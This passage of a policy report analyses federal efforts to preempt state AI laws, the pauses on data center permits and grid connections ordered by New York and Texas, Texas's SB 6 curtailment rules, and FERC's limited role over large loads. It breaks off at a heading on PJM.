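Until Congress acts, the federal government needs an argument that works under existing law. The most obvious is that state AI laws conflict with federal policy. Because there is no comprehensive federal AI statute, anyone making this argument has to find the conflict in an older law.

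On July 1, 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive conduct, and the FTC (2026) argues that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts its AI's answers to serve an ideological goal. If a state law pushes the company to do this, the FTC argues, the company can't obey both laws, so the state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

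This is a form of conflict preemption, and its weakness is that the alleged deception depends on the company hiding what it does. A company that told its customers how a state law had affected its model could apparently obey both laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2026), a privacy group, objects that the FTC never showed why complying with a state law would be deceptive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026) argues that the commission can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The law firm Steptoe describes the document as guidance rather than a rule, so a judge could disagree with it.

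Even if the theory succeeded, it would apply only to laws that change what a model tells people. SB 53 requires reports about a model but does not change its answers, and a permit for a cooling plant has even less to do with them.

The second theory relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In his order, Trump complains that some state AI laws reach beyond state borders. California's rules for frontier developers do affect a company that trains its models in Texas.

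*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold there came from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court held that large effects outside California did not by themselves make the law unconstitutional. It explained that the doctrine's main purpose is to stop states from favouring their own businesses over outsiders. A challenger can still argue that a law burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state, but the justices disagreed about how courts should weigh the two, and the pork producers lost. An AI law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike therefore starts from a fairly strong position.

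The First Amendment is probably the biggest threat to SB 53. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and most of the act consists of duties to publish or report. Trump told the commerce secretary to look for state laws that impose such duties. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its product, such as its ingredients. But assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes much more judgment, and a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to express an opinion.

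These theories are weaker against a host state's powers over land and electricity. A building permit doesn't compel speech, and the building is inside the state. A Commerce Clause challenge is difficult if the state refuses permits to local and out-of-state companies on the same terms. The White House campaign mostly threatens state power over models, though other federal laws can limit state power over land and electricity.

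### Colorado rewrites its law before a judge rules

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to make disclosures, report problems and take steps to prevent discrimination. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI alleged that the act compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law.

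The Justice Department asked to join the case about two weeks later. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), this was apparently the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while exempting systems designed to increase diversity. The claim it announced did not rest on preemption or interstate commerce. The equal protection argument would not work against a law like SB 53, which does not concern discrimination.

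Colorado gave in and replaced its AI law before any judge ruled on the suits. On May 14, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

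The lawsuits were not the only cause. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act, and Jenner & Block report that they had been unable to agree on much else. But they reached an agreement within weeks of the Justice Department going to court. The federal government got much of what it wanted without having its argument tested in court. Colorado had no judgment to appeal, and there was no ruling to discourage the department from challenging another state's law.

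Federal pressure on Colorado continued after the state rewrote its AI act. In its July announcement, the FTC named the act as a law that appears to make companies alter their models' output. The news service Stateline reports that the legislature had already repealed the provision in question, which would mean the FTC was warning companies about a rule that no longer existed. PPC Land (2026), however, describes the revised act as the target.

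In Utah, Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia wrote HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state Senate. Ko and Stroud also mention industry opposition, and they describe an Arizona proposal to label misleading AI-generated media that lost momentum after the December order. They took part in the early discussions in Arizona and say only that the order may have been part of the reason.

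Other states have resisted the pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked him to veto it. California passed two more AI laws in September. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring his bill back. Ko and Stroud argue that the number of new laws is a poor measure of the pressure's effect, because the pressure falls mostly on bills about developers and frontier models. That is plausible, but bills fail for many reasons, and two or three examples are too few to confirm it.

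Pressure of this kind also takes time. It can persuade legislators to drop a bill during a months-long session, but it would have less effect on a governor who used an existing power within days. Washington would need a court order to stop the governor.

### Congress moves from a freeze to a floor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would leave laws on the use of AI in place.

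Unlike the 2025 freeze, the draft included federal rules. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, much as they do under SB 53, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft itself does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, so a state might be able to threaten larger fines while having no say over what the rules require.

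Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, which they warned the industry would use in court to attack other state laws. Their worry is reasonable because the line between development and use is blurry. If a state ordered a company to withdraw a released model until the company had retrained it, lawyers could argue about whether the order regulated development or use.

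On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and government purchasing rules.

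On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. As of November 29, she had not released the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

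The shutdown order California is considering is a good test of how much power these proposals would leave to the states. No court has considered any of the proposals, so the last column gives only the most likely reading of the publicly available wording.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on a California shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze (2025) | All laws regulating AI models or systems | Blocked |
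| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws on model development, for three years | Blocked for models in training; unclear for released models |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Outside the three areas, but open to an implied-preemption claim |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Laws less protective than the federal one | Survives if it counts as more protective |

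The third row reflects the Arizona immigration case, where the state law was preempted even though the express preemption clause did not cover it. A developer facing a shutdown could argue that Congress had chosen a system of reports and audits, and that a state's power to halt a model interferes with that system. A clause expressly preserving state emergency powers would answer this argument.

A different difficulty with floor preemption is that someone must decide which law is more protective. This is easy for minimum wages, where anyone can compare two numbers, and for some AI rules, since a 48-hour deadline for reporting an incident is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. A shutdown order and an annual audit are harder to compare because they are different kinds of rule. If a judge had to compare them during an emergency, the company might get its suspension before the judge reached a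 decision.

### The governors' position and the new Congress

State leaders have not asked for a veto over national AI use. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), published on November 22, contains recommendations from a bipartisan council. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors want Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope and the states to keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reports in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) that the governors also want the federal government to lead on national security and infrastructure, and that they will judge any preemption bill by the association's principles of federalism.

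A president's misuse of frontier compute would be a national risk, so the governors' formula would leave it to Washington. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said in a December 1 debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The states are fighting much harder to keep their power to regulate chatbots and fraud than to keep any power to restrain the president.

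Newsom called his experts' plan "a template" for federal regulation when he presented it in Washington on November 18, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). But if Congress copied the shutdown order into federal law, it would probably give a federal agency the power to issue it. That could help with a model that had escaped human control, but the officials holding the power would answer to the president they might need to use it against.

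The outgoing Congress could still act. On November 22, Obernolte said that a bipartisan AI bill could pass before the end of the year because major parts had already cleared their committees. Republicans tried to use the year-end defence bill for preemption in 2025, but the bill is attracting different AI proposals this time. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add limits on chip exports to China, possibly including provisions from the Chip Security Act. They do not mention preemption in connection with the bill.

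In January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can block a vote on a freeze on state laws and advance Trahan's floor. They can't enact the floor over Trump's veto without Republican help, because an override takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Unless Trump accepts a floor, the most likely result is that no federal statute becomes law and the states keep their current legal powers.

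The elections also changed who holds those powers. Democrats will have 30 governorships, and they won the attorney general's office in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa, all of which host large AI data centers. These officials may be more willing to confront Trump than their predecessors. But Trump still has the tools that don't depend on Congress. The task force can keep suing, and agencies can keep attaching conditions to grants until a court stops them. As of late November, neither the task force's lawsuits nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling on whether a state AI law must give way to federal law.

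## New York and Texas: governors who paused new data centers

While Congress argued over state laws on AI models, two governors paused new data centers using ordinary powers over pollution, water and the electricity grid, without relying on new laws. Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, acted on July 14, 2026, and Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, followed on August 3.

### What New York stopped

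A company that wants to build a data center needs permission from several bodies. The town or county decides whether its zoning rules allow one on the site, and issues the building permit. The state's environmental agency regulates air pollution from turbines and generators, damage to wetlands, the use and discharge of water, and runoff from the construction site. The utility and the grid operator study and approve the data center's connection to the grid, a process called interconnection.

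Hochul's Executive Order 62 concerns only discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, which officials may refuse after weighing the application. It does not cover ministerial permits, which go to anyone who meets the listed conditions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the department must leave undecided any application to build or expand a data center that uses or could use at least 50 megawatts. Applications that the department had judged complete before July 14 can continue.

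The order exempts existing data centers and projects that already have all their permits, as the Rockland County Business Journal (2026) reports. Towns can still approve zoning and buildings, so a large project that needs no discretionary state permit may escape the pause. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, adds that developers can still sign up for the state's existing general permits for water discharges, which set the same conditions for a whole class of projects.

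Splitting one campus into several smaller buildings would probably not avoid the threshold. *New York State E.O. 62* (ISOC LIVE, 2026) summarises the definition as covering a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites. But two 40-megawatt sites in different towns would apparently both fall outside the definition.

The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes an environmental study of the whole industry, covering energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order contains no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, 2026), so the pause could last longer.

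Hochul's legal authority is also unsettled. Davis Wright Tremaine questions whether a governor may suspend permit processing by executive action, and whether the order amounts to a new regulation that skipped formal rulemaking. A statute would largely remove both doubts. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that on June 4 the legislature passed a bill imposing a one-year moratorium on certain permits, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes Hochul's order as narrower than the bill.

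As of November 23, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The industry prefers her version of the pause. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that she had taken "a pretty moderate position" (*Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026).

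### Texas pauses the grid, then the permits

Texas matters more for frontier compute because it has more large AI data centers than any other state. By August its main grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

These figures come from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), which announced the pause of August 3. Abbott directed ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission, the state's utility regulator, to audit every data center in the interconnection process before any of them could move forward. He wanted five kinds of information about each project:

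- the tax breaks and other public money it receives or expects
- its electricity use, and how much of its power it will generate itself
- its water use, water sources and cooling technology
- its plans to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbours
- its ownership and controlling interests

Only the question about ownership relates to who controls the compute, and the answer may not identify that party, because an owner may rent the whole building to someone else. The list has no questions about tenants or what they will run.

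The August pause relied on a procedure that Texas already had. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, imposed disclosure and curtailment duties on large loads of 75 megawatts or more (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). ERCOT was preparing to study a first group of projects, known as Batch Zero, together. It had planned to send utilities its classification of these projects by August 7, according to Akin's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* (2026). After Abbott's directive, it announced that it would miss that date and ask the commission for an exception to the timetable. The pause mostly affected about 300 large projects, according to Texas Standard. Projects must get through the study before they can connect, so ERCOT did not have to disconnect anyone or reject any application.

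Abbott exaggerated when he called this a pause on all new data centers. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of at least 75 megawatts, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects that built their own power plants and stayed off the grid were exempt in practice, and ERCOT does not run the grid in El Paso or in parts of East Texas and the Panhandle. Linklaters notes that the directive also did not affect data centers already operating.

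On September 21, Abbott closed most of these gaps by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data center projects. TCEQ told KERA News that it had paused all air and water permits for infrastructure directly supporting data centers. A private gas plant needs an air permit regardless of its location, so the pause now covered projects that did not need the grid.

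The legal basis for this second step looks weaker. Troutman Pepper Locke traces the state's oversight of grid connections to Senate Bill 6, but TCEQ cited only the governor's direction for its pause. In his letter, quoted in Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*, Abbott argued that no state agency should approve data centers until the audits produced the information other agencies needed. A developer could have replied that TCEQ must decide an air permit on the grounds in the environmental statutes, which don't include an unfinished electricity audit. But the permit pause lasted less than eight weeks, which is very little time for a lawsuit.

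TCEQ also had trouble keeping to the pause. In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some data center construction permits were still going through. TCEQ said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated electronic filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

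On November 3 Abbott lost his bid for re-election. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and TCEQ resumed reviewing permits. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not published its findings, which are due on December 10. TCEQ soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to a Politico report cited in Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on new large grid connections remained in place, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

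Abbott started and ended the permit pause without a vote in the legislature. This lets a governor act quickly, but a president who wanted a similar pause lifted would only have to persuade one person.

| Permission | Who grants it | New York since July 14 | Texas, September 21 to November 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Local government | Continue | Outside the governor's orders |
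| Discretionary air and water permits | State environmental agency | On hold at 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete | On hold for data center projects |
| Coverage under existing general water permits | State environmental agency | Continues | On hold, though some construction permits got through |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Continues, with new rules under study | On hold in ERCOT's area at 75 megawatts or more |

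### Other states and cities

Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, to pause data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027 (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24 because it would have disrupted jobs tied to a project already underway (Reuters, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*, 2026). States want the jobs and taxes that data centers bring, so local economic interests can defeat a pause before the federal government gets involved.

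Pennsylvania set conditions on new data centers instead of pausing them. Under Governor Josh Shapiro's order of August 18, developers must fund their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental and transparency standards, and get local approval before the state will issue its permits (McGuireWoods, 2026). The local approval requirement gives a town something close to a veto over a new site, but no say over one that is already running.

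Local governments elsewhere have had mixed results in restricting data centers. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban with 88% of the vote, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hood County twice rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that the county had no legal authority to pass one. Counties have only the powers their state gives them. Hill County, which is rural, passed a moratorium in May but withdrew it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city with a moratorium.

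In the November elections, voters in 38 local jurisdictions considered at least 41 data center measures and approved nearly every moratorium among them, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Several governors elected that month had promised statewide pauses. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wants to stop all data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia wants a pause on all new construction. Amy Acton of Ohio supports a moratorium until data centers meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs, though she hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order.

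All three are Democrats, but Acton's Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, also promised to halt projects by executive order on his first day, according to Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*. Ramaswamy's promise and Abbott's pause suggest that a governor of either party might stop construction if enough voters wanted it.

### Why the governors acted

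Voters' concerns were mostly practical. When Abbott began his review in June, he cited household electricity costs, water for communities and the needs of neighbourhoods (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). In August he added grid reliability. Hochul gave similar reasons, and her order also warned that utilities might build for data centers that never open and leave other customers to pay.

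In May, Hochul said she was not considering a flat moratorium, but by July she had imposed one. WXXI News reports that 30 applications were pending and that their scale helped convince her. An August poll by Siena University found that voters supported her pause by two to one. President Trump criticised it, according to The Texas Tribune, but she went on to make it a centrepiece of her re-election campaign.

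None of these stated reasons concerns who would control the compute. The policies apply equally to a data center that trains a military model and one that stores bank records if both use the same amount of power and water. A developer that solves the power and water problems can expect a permit, whoever its customers are.

The pauses are also meant to be temporary. Michael Thomas of Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, found that most of the candidates for governor wanted a moratorium only until new rules were written. He expects the rules to depend on next year's legislatures (Thomas 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). In Texas, Republicans still control the state Senate 19–12, so Hinojosa will need their agreement.

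Some lasting rules already exist, and they set financial requirements for developers. According to Rystad Energy, a developer in Virginia that signs a contract from January onwards must commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. A one-gigawatt site could therefore require $1.5 billion in collateral. That would stop many speculative developers, but it is small compared with the roughly $32 billion cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Rules like this might leave the largest AI companies with less competition for electricity.

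### How much compute the pauses could affect

Using Cleanview's project tracker the day after the election, Thomas estimated that 41% of planned American data center capacity is in states whose governors have imposed or promised a pause. He counted nine such states, with 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity. Texas has 88.4 gigawatts of that, and Texas, Ohio and Georgia together have more than four-fifths of it.

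The number of states depends on how one counts. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* listed 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause. More importantly, planned capacity includes many projects that will never be built. Developers often request power in several places before choosing one, which helps explain how Texas received requests for 474 gigawatts.

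Rystad Energy tried to estimate how much capacity a pause would actually delay. It expects developers to build only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030, and thinks only 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs approval. Rystad estimates that a new pause imposed by Hinojosa in January and lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts. Another year would raise the figure to more than 10, though most of the delayed capacity would still be running by the end of 2030. These are forecasts from one firm, and they depend on how fast companies build and how strictly Texas enforces the pause. Still, the gap between 158.6 gigawatts and 3 is large enough to show that the 41% figure measures political exposure and is a poor guide to lost computing power.

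Thomas puts sites under construction at 56.7 gigawatts nationwide and calls them "less exposed" to the pauses, because the candidates' promises concern new construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in its top 20 states is already being built. SemiAnalysis expects another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, but construction had not started on most of it. The firm considers a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to the American buildout.

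A host state therefore has the most influence over compute that is two or more years away. A governor who feared that a future president would misuse a much larger AI workforce could use a long pause to slow the growth of the compute that workforce would run on. But the resulting shortage would also affect universities, hospitals and the president's political opponents, and the president would keep access to every site already operating. Developers could also try to build in another state.

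### Could a state refuse a permit because of how the chips will be used?

States probably cannot check national control of frontier AI compute under the permit laws that New York and Texas used. No court appears to have decided this exact question, but an environmental agency has only the powers that statutes give it. A turbine emits the same pollution whether the data center's chips train a weapons model or recommend films, so the chips' use gives the agency no ground for refusing an air permit. If an agency refused the permit because it disliked the customer, the developer could ask a state court to overturn the decision as outside the agency's authority.

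New York's order exempts data centers used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and it also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, by name. State officials may therefore have to ask what a data center is for. But the exemptions depend on the main purpose of the whole building, and they determine which projects escape a pause, not which ones the state will refuse. They might even help a frontier developer, which could argue that a site used only to train experimental models is a research facility.

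A legislature could pass a law allowing the state to deny a data center a permit because of how its computing power would be used. For example, the law could deny permits to any site that trained models using more than 10^26 operations unless the operator agreed to report its largest jobs to the state. The state would rely on its police power, and no federal AI statute currently displaces such a law. The White House wants Congress to protect zoning laws but stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress did so, a court would have to decide whether the permit law was a zoning law or a regulation of AI development.

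The law could also raise a First Amendment problem if it depended on the content of a model's output. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes and schools because the city was concerned with their effects on the neighbourhood, such as crime, rather than the content of the films. A state could make a similar argument if it restricted large training runs because they strained the grid. Refusing a permit because a model might produce propaganda for the president would be much harder to defend.

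A law that refused permits only to data centers serving the federal government would come closest to checking the president, but it would also be the easiest to strike down because it would conflict with intergovernmental immunity, as Washington State's Hanford law did. A law that covered data centers regardless of their customers would be more likely to survive in court, but it would also restrict companies the state wanted to attract.

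Even if a state could lawfully refuse a permit, it would have to decide before the chips arrive, when the developer may not know who will rent them. The tenants can also change after the building opens. The state could write lasting conditions into the permit, much as air permits can limit how many hours a generator runs each year. For example, it might require the operator to report when a new customer takes over most of the chips. Officials would then need a way to check the reports and the power to act against a data center already running.

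## Who may switch off a running data center: the Texas grid law and the PJM ruling

A data center with permits still needs a constant supply of electricity, and when a region runs short, someone has to decide which customers lose power first. Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes it easier to cut off large new data centers in a shortage. In 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., tried to make new data centers lose power first. Federal regulators rejected most of that plan, partly because the choice belonged to the states.

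### How Washington and the states divide the grid

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides the regulation of electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose members the president appoints, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate the siting of power plants, the local lines that deliver power, and retail sales to final customers. If a plant in Pennsylvania sells electricity to a utility in Ohio, FERC regulates the sale. When the utility sells that electricity to a data center in Columbus, the sale is retail and Ohio regulates it.

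The line is less clear than this example suggests, because retail customers' behavior affects the wholesale market. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on what wholesale markets pay customers for using less power, even though those customers buy it at retail. The rule was easier to defend because it let state regulators bar customers in their states from taking part.

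Most of Texas lies outside this arrangement. FERC's authority over rates depends on interstate commerce, and ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas and runs independently of the large grids to its east and west. A few controlled links carry limited power across the border, under federal orders that leave Texas utilities free of FERC's rate regulation. In 1976 a company with utilities on both sides of the border sent power from Texas into Oklahoma for a few hours, hoping to bring the Texas grid under federal regulation. Other Texas utilities disconnected from its system to protect their independence.

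FERC can still enforce reliability standards in ERCOT. But the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT's wholesale market and transmission rates, which FERC regulates elsewhere. Texas therefore has more control over a data center's electricity than Ohio or Virginia does.

### What Texas requires of new data centers

Governor Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that data centers and other large, non-critical customers on the ERCOT grid must now accept curtailment during firm load shed. Firm load shed is the last resort in a power shortage, when utilities protect the rest of the grid by cutting off customers who have paid for uninterrupted service.

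The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies most of its large-load rules to sites whose total demand would exceed 75 megawatts after a new or expanded connection. The Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold but not raise it. A one-gigawatt campus has more than 13 times the 75-megawatt demand.

The act contains three ways to reduce a data center's demand:

| Measure | Which sites | When | What the site must do |
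|---|---|---|---|
| Paid reduction | Volunteers using at least 75 megawatts | When ERCOT expects an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Stay curtailed until the alert ends or it is safe to return |
| Backup-power order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose generators can cover at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used its other available market services | Run the generators or cut demand |
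| Firm load shed | Customers that connect to the transmission grid after 2025, with exceptions for certain critical industrial and gas facilities | Last resort | Give up grid power |

The last measure has no 75-megawatt minimum and covers any customer that takes power directly from the high-voltage lines, as the largest data centers do. The local utility must have a protocol for curtailing each of these sites, and any necessary equipment must be in place before the site connects. A data center that connected before 2026 is exempt from this requirement, although its utility may be able to cut it off by older means.

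ERCOT, a nonprofit corporation that the utility commission oversees, starts the process. For a backup-power order, it directs the local utility, which then directs the data center. The governor has no formal role, but he appoints the utility commissioners, and Abbott's pause on approvals showed that ERCOT will act on a governor's directive.

Some important details depend on rules outside the act. ERCOT decides when in an emergency it may warn sites with backup generators. The act requires "reasonable notice" but does not set a number of hours, and the commission writes the standards for connecting large loads. Data centers must tell their utilities about their generators and any duplicate requests for power elsewhere in Texas. The act does not require them to disclose who rents the chips or what is computed on them.

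### A winter emergency, step by step

Suppose a 300-megawatt data center joined the ERCOT grid in mid-2026 and has enough diesel generators to run the whole site. A severe freeze is approaching.

1. ERCOT expects a shortage and calls on the customers in its paid program at least a day ahead. The data center never joined, so it keeps running on grid power.
2. The freeze knocks out several gas plants and ERCOT's reserves fall. It declares an energy emergency and warns large sites with backup generators that they may have to use them.
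3. ERCOT calls on the reserves it has bought from power plants and customers. It holds back the services that respond automatically to a fall in the grid's frequency, because these protect the system if another plant fails.
4. The shortage continues, so ERCOT directs the utility to make the data center run its generators or cut its demand. The operator starts the generators. The grid no longer has to supply 300 megawatts, and the chips keep working.
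5. If that is still not enough, ERCOT orders firm load shed. The utility consults large customers where it can and then cuts them off under its protocol. A data center without generators shuts down once its batteries run out, while the one in this example is already on diesel and barely notices.
6. Reserves recover, and ERCOT lets the utilities reconnect everyone. A developer whose training run stopped restarts it from the last saved copy, having lost some hours or days.

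A data center with backup generators can usually relieve the grid, as SB 6 requires, without stopping any computation. A 300-megawatt site with 150 megawatts of generators could apparently comply with the backup-power order by running them while still drawing the other 150 megawatts from the grid, since the act requires either generation or curtailment. A site whose generators cover less than half its demand is not subject to that order and would normally keep its grid power until firm load shed began.

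Generators can't run forever, though, because diesel has to arrive by truck and the act does not excuse a site from its emissions limits. Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt site implies that heavy use of diesel generators can quickly involve the state's air regulator. An operator might have to choose between breaking its air permit and turning off some chips, unless officials relaxed the limits for the emergency.

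Emergencies this severe are rare. Before SB 6, ERCOT had ordered rotating outages only four times since the late 1980s. The longest, during the winter storm of February 2021, lasted nearly three days.

### FERC turns down a larger role

Outside ERCOT, the Trump administration wanted the federal government to take charge of connecting data centers to the grid. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal under Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, as Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* explains. Enchanted Rock sells backup power, so it has an interest in the outcome. One of Wright's principles would have given large loads a 60-day study if they agreed to curtailment or to run their own generators.

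Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* quotes the Energy Department's claim that connecting large loads to the transmission system "falls squarely within [FERC's] jurisdiction". According to the law firm White & Case, the department also said its approach would not infringe on state authority over retail sales or the siting of power plants. This did not reassure state regulators, because a federal rule on how data centers join the grid could affect how much power their utilities must obtain and which customers pay for it.

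An energy secretary can require FERC to consider a rule but not to adopt it. In January 2018, FERC unanimously rejected an earlier secretary's proposal to support coal and nuclear plants.

FERC was cautious again in December 2025, when it ruled on data centers located beside power plants in PJM. Akin notes that it avoided deciding whether it had authority over connecting retail customers to the grid. FERC also affirmed the states' "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales, the siting of generators and the mix of power sources, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In March 2026, FERC denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor. According to RTO Insider, the monitor wanted large loads to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them.

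On June 18, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, which do not include ERCOT, to show that its rules dealt adequately with large loads or to propose better ones. White & Case reports that FERC expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over large-load interconnection. FERC sought only to make the operators' rules clear and consistent about how they study transmission service for large-load customers, and it left retail service and plant siting to the states.

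Alongside the orders, FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to fix the problems, as Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). A later commission might also claim the authority this one declined. Judges would then have to decide whether the Federal Power Act allowed it, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

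### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

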